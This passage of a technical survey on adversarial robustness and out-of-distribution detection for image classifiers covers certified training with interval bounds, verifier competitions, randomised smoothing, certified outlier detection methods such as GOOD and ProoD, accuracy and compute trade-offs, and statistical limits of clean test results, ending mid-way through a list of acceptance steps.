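Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for two linear layers only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. The two-unit network violates this condition because x₁ reaches the output with a weight of +1 through h₂ and −1 through h₁. Under this condition, a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights can have freely chosen signs for only 19 of its 100 overall input-output relationships.

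The restriction lowers accuracy, as their comparison of methods on CIFAR-10 shows. The table is for a small four-layer network and a perturbation budget of 2/255, and the IBP-R row comes from earlier literature.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | Not reported |
| IBP-R, which uses IBP as a weak penalty | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
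| SABR, which applies IBP to a small part of the allowed region | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP on the whole region | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Pure IBP training had the tightest bounds but the lowest certified accuracy of the three methods with reported figures, because certified accuracy counts only photos the network classifies correctly. At 8/255, where proofs are harder, the order by certified accuracy changed to SABR (31.2%), IBP (31.0%) and IBP-R (27.9%).

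The best recent methods for ReLU networks therefore mix IBP with adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x + δ) + α · IBP loss

where PGD finds δ by attacking the student, and the teacher has already gone through adversarial training. The paper reports the highest certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks. In its tests, matching the teacher's output probabilities certified up to 5.4 percentage points more than matching its internal features.

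A mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value at the end of training does not prove that the network is robust. A verifier has to certify its robustness afterwards.

Mao and colleagues found that widening a network steadily increased the share of training images that IBP could certify, while adding layers helped only up to a depth of seven. A developer who wants certificates should probably choose a wide, moderately deep network.

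### Stronger verifiers and the 2026 competition

A verifier can get tighter bounds than IBP by tracking formulas as well as ranges. In the example, it would record that h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂, cancel x₁ and get the exact range. This works because both units stay on throughout the region. If a unit might switch off, the verifier encloses its ReLU between two straight lines, which brings back some error.

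When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into one case with an undecided unit on and another with it off, then bounds each case separately. Twenty undecided units could require about a million cases, so efficiency depends heavily on which units are split.

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. The team behind α,β-CROWN had won four years in a row by 2024, according to *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024).

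A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so one error cancels 15 successes. The organisers then rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A high score therefore shows only that a tool did well compared with the others, which it can do without solving most of the problems. Each benchmark has a total time limit of six hours, or 3.6 minutes per problem if there are 100.

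Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants choose their settings before seeing the final test sets. But the organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a failure has to produce an input that demonstrates it. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found the failure.

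Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a computer running the network rounds at every step. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 competition required the counterexample's input to obey the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the failure condition by no more than 0.0001 still earned full points but couldn't refute another tool's proof.

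Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring the proved logit lead to exceed a small margin instead of zero.

### Certified accuracy on standard benchmarks

Mao and colleagues' results with SABR and widened networks show how much certified accuracy depends on the dataset and budget:

| Dataset and budget per value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
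|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.6% | 35.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 29.0% | 21.4% |

These figures are from 2023, and papers on newer methods report improvements, but gains in this field are small. On MNIST at 0.3, widening the SABR network raised certified accuracy by only half a point, and Mao and colleagues say gains of that size are similar to several years of progress in training methods.

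For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack at 8/255 had 93.6% accuracy on unaltered photos and 75.3% robust accuracy. A developer who requires proofs at that perturbation limit currently has to accept a network that is much less accurate on unaltered photos. The 35.0% and 75.3% figures come from different networks, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on one network's robust accuracy.

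*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls a different approach, based on Lipschitz constants, the undisputed leader at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A Lipschitz constant, like the product of layer norms described earlier, limits how much a network can stretch any change in its input. If the constant is 1 and distance is measured in a straight line, a change of length r can alter the gap between two logits by at most √2 · r, so a lead of 0.5 can't disappear within a distance of 0.35. The same reasoning works for a limit on each pixel, with a constant suited to that measure.

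Verification also takes a lot of computing power. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four H100 graphics processors per machine to calculate certified accuracy on every dataset except MNIST.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers, so it works with any design. It turns the network into a new classifier that answers by vote:

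1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the network on every copy and take the most common class as the answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a cautious lower limit on p, the probability that the network gives this class to a noisy copy.
4. If the lower limit is above one half, certify the answer within a straight-line distance R.

The radius, which *RRISE* (2026) credits to Cohen and others (2019), is

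R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, a p of 60% gives a radius of 0.06, 90% gives 0.32 and 99% gives 0.58.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Suppose the network classifies images on one side of a flat boundary as "coat" and those on the other as "dress". If noise carries a photo across the boundary 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations (2.33σ) away. The vote changes only when the photo itself reaches the boundary. For the same p, no other shape of boundary would let a smaller change to the photo flip the vote.

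The guarantee is probabilistic because step 3 relies on a sample. Suppose the developer accepts a 0.1% risk that the lower limit is too high. If the limit is right, no perturbation within the radius changes the vote, but if it is too high, the stated radius may be too large. The 0.1% is therefore the risk of a wrong limit, not the share of perturbations that succeed. On average, at most about ten in 10,000 certificates should rest on a wrong limit. The certificate covers only the vote, not the original network run once without noise.

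The number of noisy copies limits the radius, because the lower limit on p stays below 100% even if every copy gets the same answer. At the same 0.1% risk and σ = 0.25, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.62, and 100,000 copies at most 0.95. More noise allows larger radii but makes the photos harder to recognise. *RRISE* estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

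*RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the votes, then uses a calibration set to turn those predictions into radii. This calibration method, called conformal prediction, normally assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, so its guarantee may fail on the OOD inputs that a developer is worried about.

#### Converting the radius

A straight-line radius allows a much smaller change per value if every value can change at once. Dividing the radius by the square root of the number of values gives that limit. For a CIFAR-10 photo with 3,072 values, a radius of 0.58 guarantees stability against changes of about 2.7/255 per value, a third of the usual budget of 8/255.

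The problem remains with far fewer inputs. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a radius of 0.05 covers changes of only 0.010 to 0.013 in each traffic measurement, although the threat the paper considers starts at 0.05.

High certified accuracies can also reflect a measure of distance that makes small changes look large. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 75.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0 on a small Jetson computer. That radius limits the sum of all the changes to a photo, which is about 0.25/255 per value when spread evenly over the photo's 3,072 values.

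On larger images, the choice is often between accuracy and speed. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the earlier methods in its comparison, at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, methods that use diffusion models were more accurate, but the new method was 9 to 12 times faster.

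### Limiting confidence around outliers

For an outlier such as a glove, the useful guarantee is that the network's confidence stays low when the input is altered. Outlier exposure lowers confidence on the outlier itself, and ACET also trains on altered outliers, but neither guarantees low confidence on alterations not used in training.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced GOOD, short for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection. For each training outlier, IBP finds the largest lead that any class could have over any other within the budget, and the loss penalises that lead. Ordinary images get the usual cross-entropy with no bounds. After training, if gₖₗ is IBP's limit on the lead of class k over class l, then confidence anywhere in the region is at most

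maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−gₖₗ)

With ten classes, if no class's score can exceed another's by more than 0.97, the network's confidence can be at most 22.7%, compared with 10% under total uncertainty. GOOD proved this limit for one CIFAR-100 photo of a chimpanzee, for every change of up to 0.01 per pixel value. A network trained with outlier exposure also had low confidence on the original photo, but a search found a change within the same range that made it overconfident.

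The training outliers still included images from some of CIFAR-10's own classes, so forcing low confidence around all of them also lowered confidence on ordinary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore made GOOD₈₀, a version that applies the bounds only to the 80% of outliers in each batch that are easiest to bound. For the rest, it penalises confidence only on the unperturbed image.

They measured the result with guaranteed AUROC, the probability that the network's confidence on a random ordinary image exceeds the proved limit on its confidence for a random outlier. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks, with CIFAR-100 photos as outliers and a budget of 0.01.

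| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outliers attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The true worst-case AUROC of GOOD₈₀ lies between 0.423 and 0.482. This is below the 0.5 of random guessing, but the comparison is one-sided because every outlier is altered to be as hard to detect as possible, while the ordinary images are unaltered. GOOD₈₀ is provably better than outlier exposure in the worst case, but clearly worse when the outliers are not attacked.

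Results were better when the outliers looked less like the ordinary images. With house numbers as the ordinary data, GOOD₁₀₀ had 96.3% accuracy and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.973 against CIFAR-100 photos, at a budget of 0.03. With handwritten digits as the ordinary data and letters as outliers, the same method cut average confidence on letters from 91.5% after ordinary training to 27.1%, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 0.033 because the budget of 0.3 was so large.

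GOOD lost little accuracy because it certifies nothing about ordinary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that IBP training to keep answers stable under perturbations of up to 2/255 had reached only 71.2% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

### A separate certified discriminator

GOOD needs a network that IBP can bound, which rules out most deep, accurate designs. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by using two networks. Their method, ProoD, adds a small discriminator that estimates q, the probability that the input is ordinary. If c(y) is the main classifier's probability for class y and K is the number of classes, the combined output is

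p(y) = q · c(y) + (1 − q) / K

When q is near zero, every class gets about 1/K whatever the classifier outputs. Since c(y) can't exceed 1, a proved limit on q also limits confidence. For example, if q stays below 0.2 throughout the budget and there are ten classes, confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28. Only the discriminator has to be simple enough for IBP.

Training takes three steps:

1. Train the discriminator on ordinary images and outliers, using IBP's highest possible q for each outlier.
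2. Freeze the discriminator and add a constant to its output.
3. Train the classifier with outlier exposure, applying the loss to the combined output.

The second step corrects an assumption that half of all inputs are outliers. Adding 3 to the log-odds that an input is ordinary multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. This preserves confidence on ordinary photos but weakens the guarantee, so the developer has to balance the two.

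Meinke and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers, again at a budget of 0.01:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outliers attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | 0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD lost no accuracy compared with outlier exposure, and its guarantee was almost as high as its score under attack. GOOD₈₀ scored higher under attack, but the attack may have missed GOOD₈₀'s worst cases. On a set of nine animal groups from ImageNet, ProoD had 97.25% accuracy and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.575 against photos of flowers. On CIFAR-100, its guaranteed AUROC was only 0.173 against CIFAR-10 photos.

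A proof can be worth having because a better attack can't lower a guaranteed AUROC. ACET's AUROC under attack, by contrast, fell from 0.880 in the 2020 experiments to 0.046 in 2021, on the same pair of datasets and at the same budget. The drop has several possible causes. The later network was retrained with different outliers and faced different attacks, and Meinke and colleagues found that ACET's training sometimes produced almost no robustness.

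The guarantees have a serious practical limit, however. Meinke and colleagues found that no method, including ProoD, could prove a useful bound on FPR95 under attack, so an attacker might still get nearly every altered outlier accepted at the FPR95 threshold. The guarantees also don't cover attacks on ordinary photos.

### Inputs arbitrarily far away

ReLU classifiers assign almost full confidence to their answers far from the data, even if their confidence is limited near known outliers. ProoD fixes this by forcing all the output weights in the discriminator to be negative during training. These weights multiply the features in the last hidden layer, which can't be negative. As an input moves away along a ray, at least one feature normally keeps growing, which drives q to zero and every class probability to 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found this growth in every case they checked.

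Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, use a single network with an extra class for outliers. Their method, PreLoad, gives that class the logit

w₁G₁² + w₂G₂² + … + b

where the Gs are the features in the last hidden layer and every w is positive. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the same features, without squares. Far enough out, the squares must grow faster, so the extra class overtakes the others. Rashid and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction for ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in the original theorem.

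In the two-class example used earlier, the leading class had a logit gap of 0.2x − 0.4. Set the other class's logit to zero and give an outlier class the logit 0.01x² − 3:

| x | Leading class, without outlier class | Leading class, with outlier class | Outlier class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88% | 86% | 2% |
| 22 | 98% | 88% | 10% |
| 52 | 99.995% | Below 0.001% | Above 99.999% |

The outlier class becomes the network's top prediction at about x = 29. The theorem guarantees that such a point exists but doesn't show where it is. If the training data end at x = 4, this network is still confidently wrong about many inputs between 4 and 29.

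Rashid and colleagues tested the method on noise images scaled up 10,000 times and on ordinary outlier datasets. The table shows FPR95 for CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Scaled-up noise | Ordinary outlier collections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Extra class without squares | 20% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

Squaring the features solved the far-away problem but made no clear difference on ordinary outliers. The gains there came from adding an extra class and training it on 300,000 outlier photos. The second column is also a measurement, not a guarantee.

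If each input has a known valid range, a fixed rule that rejects values outside it also catches everything in the first column. The proof is more useful where no such range exists. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which transformers use, keeps logits bounded and so prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%. But a bounded gap between logits can still be large enough to produce near-certainty.

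### Unusual inputs outside the certified regions

Certified regions around photos are tiny compared with ordinary variation. A certificate might cover changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, but photographing the same glove from another angle can change many pixels by far more, so a certificate for the first photo doesn't cover the second. Even certifying thousands of glove photos is only evidence, like results on any test set, that the network will handle the next one.

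A developer could compute a stability certificate for each input as it arrives, but a stable answer can still be wrong. The clothing classifier might label a teapot "bag" and get a valid certificate that the label won't change anywhere within the budget.

A proof can cover a whole set of extreme inputs if the network takes few inputs and the set has simple limits. The format used in VNN-COMP allows safety rules over wide ranges as well as small perturbations. Suppose the storm forecaster takes six measurements. A developer could use a verifier to try to prove that the forecast is at least 50 metres per second for every central pressure between 850 and 900 hectopascals, with the other five measurements inside stated ranges. The proof would hold for storms stronger than any in the training data.

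The rule has to come from physics or expert judgement, and it may be wrong for some combinations inside those ranges. It would also allow a forecast of 50 metres per second when the true speed is 80. For images, the rule is hard even to write, because no list of pixel ranges picks out the photos that show a flooded road.

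## Weighing the costs and judging the evidence

A defence can work as intended and still not be worth using. Most applications receive far more ordinary inputs than unusual ones, so a small drop in performance on ordinary inputs can outweigh a large gain on unusual ones.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The clearest comparison is between two networks of the same design. On RobustBench, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 has 94.8% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photos and 0% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training with 20 million generated images raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 67.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photos by 2.3 points, to 92.4%.

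Most defended networks have paid more. *VanillaBench* compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design:

| Dataset and budget | Average loss of ordinary accuracy (points) | Same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 17.5 | 14.0 |

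About half of the matches use a related design because the exact design's ordinary accuracy wasn't available. The exact-match figure for CIFAR-100 comes from only ten networks.

The gain in robustness can also shrink after publication. A network with the MeanSparse modification holds the CIFAR-10 record under AutoAttack, at 75.3%, but RobustBench now lists the network's best known robust accuracy as 73.1%, after an attack that approximates the gradient of the modified step. The top entry is now an unmodified network with 93.7% ordinary and 73.7% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack cut MeanSparse's robust accuracy from 44.8% to 42.3%, and an unmodified network now ranks first there too.

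Whether 2.3 points is a fair price depends on how many inputs an attacker alters. If that share is a, and every error costs the same, the two WideResNets make equally many errors when

2.34 · (1 − a) = 67.31 · a

which gives a = 3.4%. For the 2018 network from Mądry and colleagues, the break-even share is 15%. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, 3.4% becomes 0.03%, or about one input in 2,900.

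*Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks training methods by the unweighted average of ordinary and robust accuracy. This measure is right only if an attacker alters half of all inputs and all errors are equally harmful. A developer should instead weight the two accuracies by the share of altered inputs expected in the application.

### Whether robustness and accuracy must conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some data no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In the paper's example, the correct class is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with it.

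Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the correct class (+1 or −1). One weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift that average from about +0.03 to −0.03, which makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the strong feature, which would take a change of 2.

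A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Suppose another classifier is 99% accurate without the attack. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and this classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of those, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where the two disagree. The attack creates the same disagreement in the other 95% of inputs, but there the weak features are wrong. The classifier is right on at most a fifth of that 95%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

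More training data can't raise this limit, because the limit applies to every possible classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it as the training set grew larger.

One objection is that the attack in this example changes the input's true class. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack therefore doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, while acknowledging that this depends on the definition. The numbers above support the objection, because an unaltered input with the attacked values would almost certainly belong to the other class. Together, the 10,000 weak features are better evidence of the class than the strong one.

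Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether images of different classes are similar enough to force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In CIFAR-10's training set, any two images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale of 0 to 1. Robustness tests usually allow changes of up to 0.031 in each value. If classes are at least 0.212 apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is right for every change smaller than half that gap, or 0.106. Three other datasets also had gaps of more than twice the usual limit on changes, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

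The classifier in that proof is defined using every possible image of every class, so the proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier can exist for well-separated data, but not how to train one. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, which produced robust networks that did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and raised both ordinary and robust test accuracy.

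*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to poor generalisation to new images, and stresses the amount of training data. The two networks from October 2020 on RobustBench fit this explanation, because extra training data raised both ordinary and robust accuracy, which a fixed trade-off wouldn't have allowed.

Robust accuracy does seem to have a ceiling at the usual perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify photos that AutoAttack had altered to fool a robust network. From this small study, they estimate that people would score about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 photos, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. This is compatible with the distances between classes, since an altered photo can look ambiguous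 without being close to any real photo of another class.

For photos, then, most of the lost accuracy probably comes from limited data and imperfect training, but a developer choosing among today's methods still has to accept the loss.

### The cost in computation

An ordinary training update takes one forward and backward pass through the network. An attack with k steps needs k more passes, one for each input gradient, so an adversarial training update takes about k + 1 passes, or about 11 for a ten-step attack.

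In timings from Golgooni and colleagues, ten-step training took 5.4 times as long as one-step training, close to the 11/2 = 5.5 that this rule predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead and estimate that a ten-step update takes 9 times as many as an ordinary one. An attack step can take fewer operations than a full training pass because it doesn't need the weight gradient.

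The table compares the main methods. The pass counts are approximate, and the accuracies come from separate experiments, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Passes per update | Other costs | Ordinary accuracy in one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping the batch gradient | 1 | Choosing a threshold | CIFAR-10: 92.4% before, 88.3% after |
| Outlier exposure | 2, with as many outliers as ordinary images | Finding outliers that contain no ordinary classes | Apple leaves: 93.4% before, 93.6% after |
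| Synthetic extremes | 1 | Simulating or generating the events | No direct test found so far |
| Adversarial training, ten steps | 11 | Often millions of generated images | CIFAR-10: 94.8% before, 92.4% after |
| Adversarially robust distillation | 11, plus the teacher's | Training a robust teacher | CIFAR-10: 93.5% with plain distillation from an ordinary teacher, 82.6% with a robust one |
| Training on interval bounds | 2 or 3 | Running a verifier afterwards | CIFAR-10: 81.2% with PGD training, 63.0% with bounds |

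Adversarial training that uses less compute can still give good results. *You Only Propagate Once*, a 2019 method designed for speed, has 87.2% ordinary and 44.8% robust accuracy on RobustBench, slightly better than the network of the same design from Mądry and colleagues.

#### Scaling up robust training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more computation can go. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images at seven levels of quality. They then fitted this formula to the loss:

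L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and better images lower E. The other letters are fitted constants, although B also depends on image quality.

With good images, the best way to use ten times more computation was to make the network about 3.6 times larger and train it on 2.7 times as many images. With the worst images, the best way was to make the network 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as many images. A developer should therefore check the quality of a generator's images before producing more of them.

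Their best network reached 74% under AutoAttack and took over 10²¹ operations to train. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. They equate this to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The prediction extends a billionfold beyond the largest run, so it could be far off, but even a large error would leave the goal out of reach by scaling alone. Still, by balancing network size and data better, they matched the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use.

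Scale also helps networks that mostly had no adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. The tests used masks, corruptions, changes of style and other alterations that need no gradients, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy under AutoAttack.

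### The cost of false alarms

Outlier detection creates ongoing work because a person or another system must handle every alarm. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, and one in 1,000 is an outlier. Its detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and 10% of outliers (an FPR95 of 10%).

| | Total | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 999,000 | 949,050 | 49,950 |
| Outliers | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
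| All inputs | 1,000,000 | 949,150 | 50,850 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms (1.8%) are real. If each check takes 30 seconds, staff spend 424 hours checking alarms, or 28 minutes per outlier found. The checks are worthwhile only if finding an outlier saves more than the cost of 56.5 checks.

Catching the last 100 outliers would raise the share of real alarms only to 2.0%. A stricter threshold that flags 0.5% of ordinary inputs and 70% of outliers would raise it to 12%, with 700 real alarms out of 5,695. The developer then has to decide whether missing 300 outliers instead of 100 is acceptable.

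FPR95 and AUROC don't help with that choice, because neither measures how the detector performs at the stricter threshold. A developer should first work out how many alarms staff can handle, then set the threshold to match and measure the share of outliers the detector catches there.

### When a new training recipe changes outlier detection

A developer can make outlier detection worse by changing how a network is trained, even if the detector stays the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, using eight sets of outliers. The networks were all trained on the same ImageNet photos and differed only in their training recipes, none of which aimed to improve outlier detection.

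Average AUROC across the detectors rose with ordinary accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, then fell slightly. Most of the networks below 76.2% had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and narrows the gaps between logits. Detectors based on confidence lost the most on these networks. A retailer who adopts adversarial training to stop altered photos may therefore find that the classifier flags fewer gloves as out-of-distribution.

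Training recipes that exceed 76.2% accuracy often use mixtures of two photos, which raises accuracy but makes the logits of ordinary photos and outliers overlap more. On average, AUROC fell only very slightly as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.08. A larger effect was that the same recipe could work well with one detector and badly with another. The pairing of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either one alone, while the kind of outlier explained 34%.

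SCALE, a detector that rescales the network's internal features, had the best average rank, but its performance depended heavily on the training recipe. GRAM, which uses statistics of features from many layers, ranked second, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than with the original recipe. For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either detectors like GRAM or a separate test for each network.

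Lower accuracy can itself make outliers harder to detect. With plain confidence as the score, average AUROC was 0.907 for distinguishing outliers from photos that the network classified correctly, but 0.677 for distinguishing them from photos it misclassified. If accuracy fell from 76% to 60% and those two figures stayed the same, overall AUROC would fall from 0.85 to 0.82.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier narrow the choice of detector without using outlier data. They measure how tightly a trained network's features cluster by class and use this to predict a shortlist. On average, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available was 55% to 80% smaller than with any fixed choice. To get that full improvement, the developer would still have to pick the best detector from the shortlist.

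The comparison of training recipes mainly covers one network design and one dataset, so its rankings may not hold for others. Its practical lesson is that developers should repeat the outlier tests and set a new threshold after any change of recipe, and doing so takes little effort.

### When outlier detection is learnable

Some guarantees are impossible for any training method. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study a learner trained only on labeled ordinary examples. They call outlier detection learnable if the learner's expected error approaches the lowest its type of classifier allows as the number of examples grows. The same learner must achieve this for every combination of ordinary data and outliers in a stated collection.

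They prove that this fails if the collection includes every possible combination, because outliers may then overlap with ordinary inputs. For example, suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs are outliers. In one case the outliers lie between 0.9 and 1, and in another between 0 and 0.1.

| Rule | Error, outliers at 0.9 to 1 | Error, outliers at 0 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
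| Flag 0.9 to 1 | 5% | 55% |
| Flag 0 to 0.1 | 55% | 5% |
| Flag both ends | 10% | 10% |
| Flag nothing | 50% | 50% |

The ordinary examples are identical in both worlds, so the learner can't use them to determine which rule to use. No rule reaches 5% in both, even with unlimited training data.

This problem disappears when outliers and ordinary inputs are completely separate, but others remain. For the fully connected networks they study, Fang and colleagues prove that detection of such separate outliers is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photos meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale photos of 28 by 28 pixels, so the result does not guarantee that a training set of realistic size is enough.

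Their positive results cover narrower cases, such as images that clearly differ from ordinary ones in content and style. They conclude that one detector shouldn't be expected to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this theory too pessimistic. They show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. A developer may then succeed without knowing in advance how much data is enough.

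Training on outliers avoids the assumption that the learner sees only ordinary examples, but it supplies information only about outliers like those in training.

### How much a clean test proves

Even for a single family of inputs, a perfect test score only puts an upper limit on a network's failure rate. If the true rate is p, the network's chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np reaches 3. Passing all n tests is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 30,000 tests, the limit is 1 in 10,000.

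The flood specification required the right answer in 99% of scenes. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 299 scenes if the network misses none, 473 if it misses one and 628 if it misses two. Getting 99 of 100 scenes right doesn't show that a network meets the requirement, because its failure rate could still be 4%.

The tests must be independent. If 30,000 video frames come from 100 floods, results for frames from the same flood tend to be alike. The evidence may then be closer to 100 tests, which would make the limit about 3%.

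Trying many networks on the same test also makes a pass weaker evidence of reliability. Suppose 20 candidates each fail on an average of one in 10,000 inputs. Each has a 5% chance of getting through a 30,000-input test without failing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer should choose a candidate using other data and run the final test once.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Passing 30,000 simulated floods supports a claim only about floods from that simulator. It does not show how the network would handle an attacker, who searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random. A certificate covers such a search, but only within a small region of inputs.

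### Accepting, restricting or rejecting a network

A developer can combine these checks into one procedure:

1. Before the final test, write down the required behaviour and highest acceptable failure rate for each family of inputs, the lowest acceptable ordinary accuracy, and the number of alarms staff can handle.
2. Compare the candidate with an ordinarily trained baseline on ordinary inputs. Check every class and rare group separately, especially after per-example clipping.
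3. Test each family separately and calculate the upper limit on its failure rate. The observed rate alone isn't enough.
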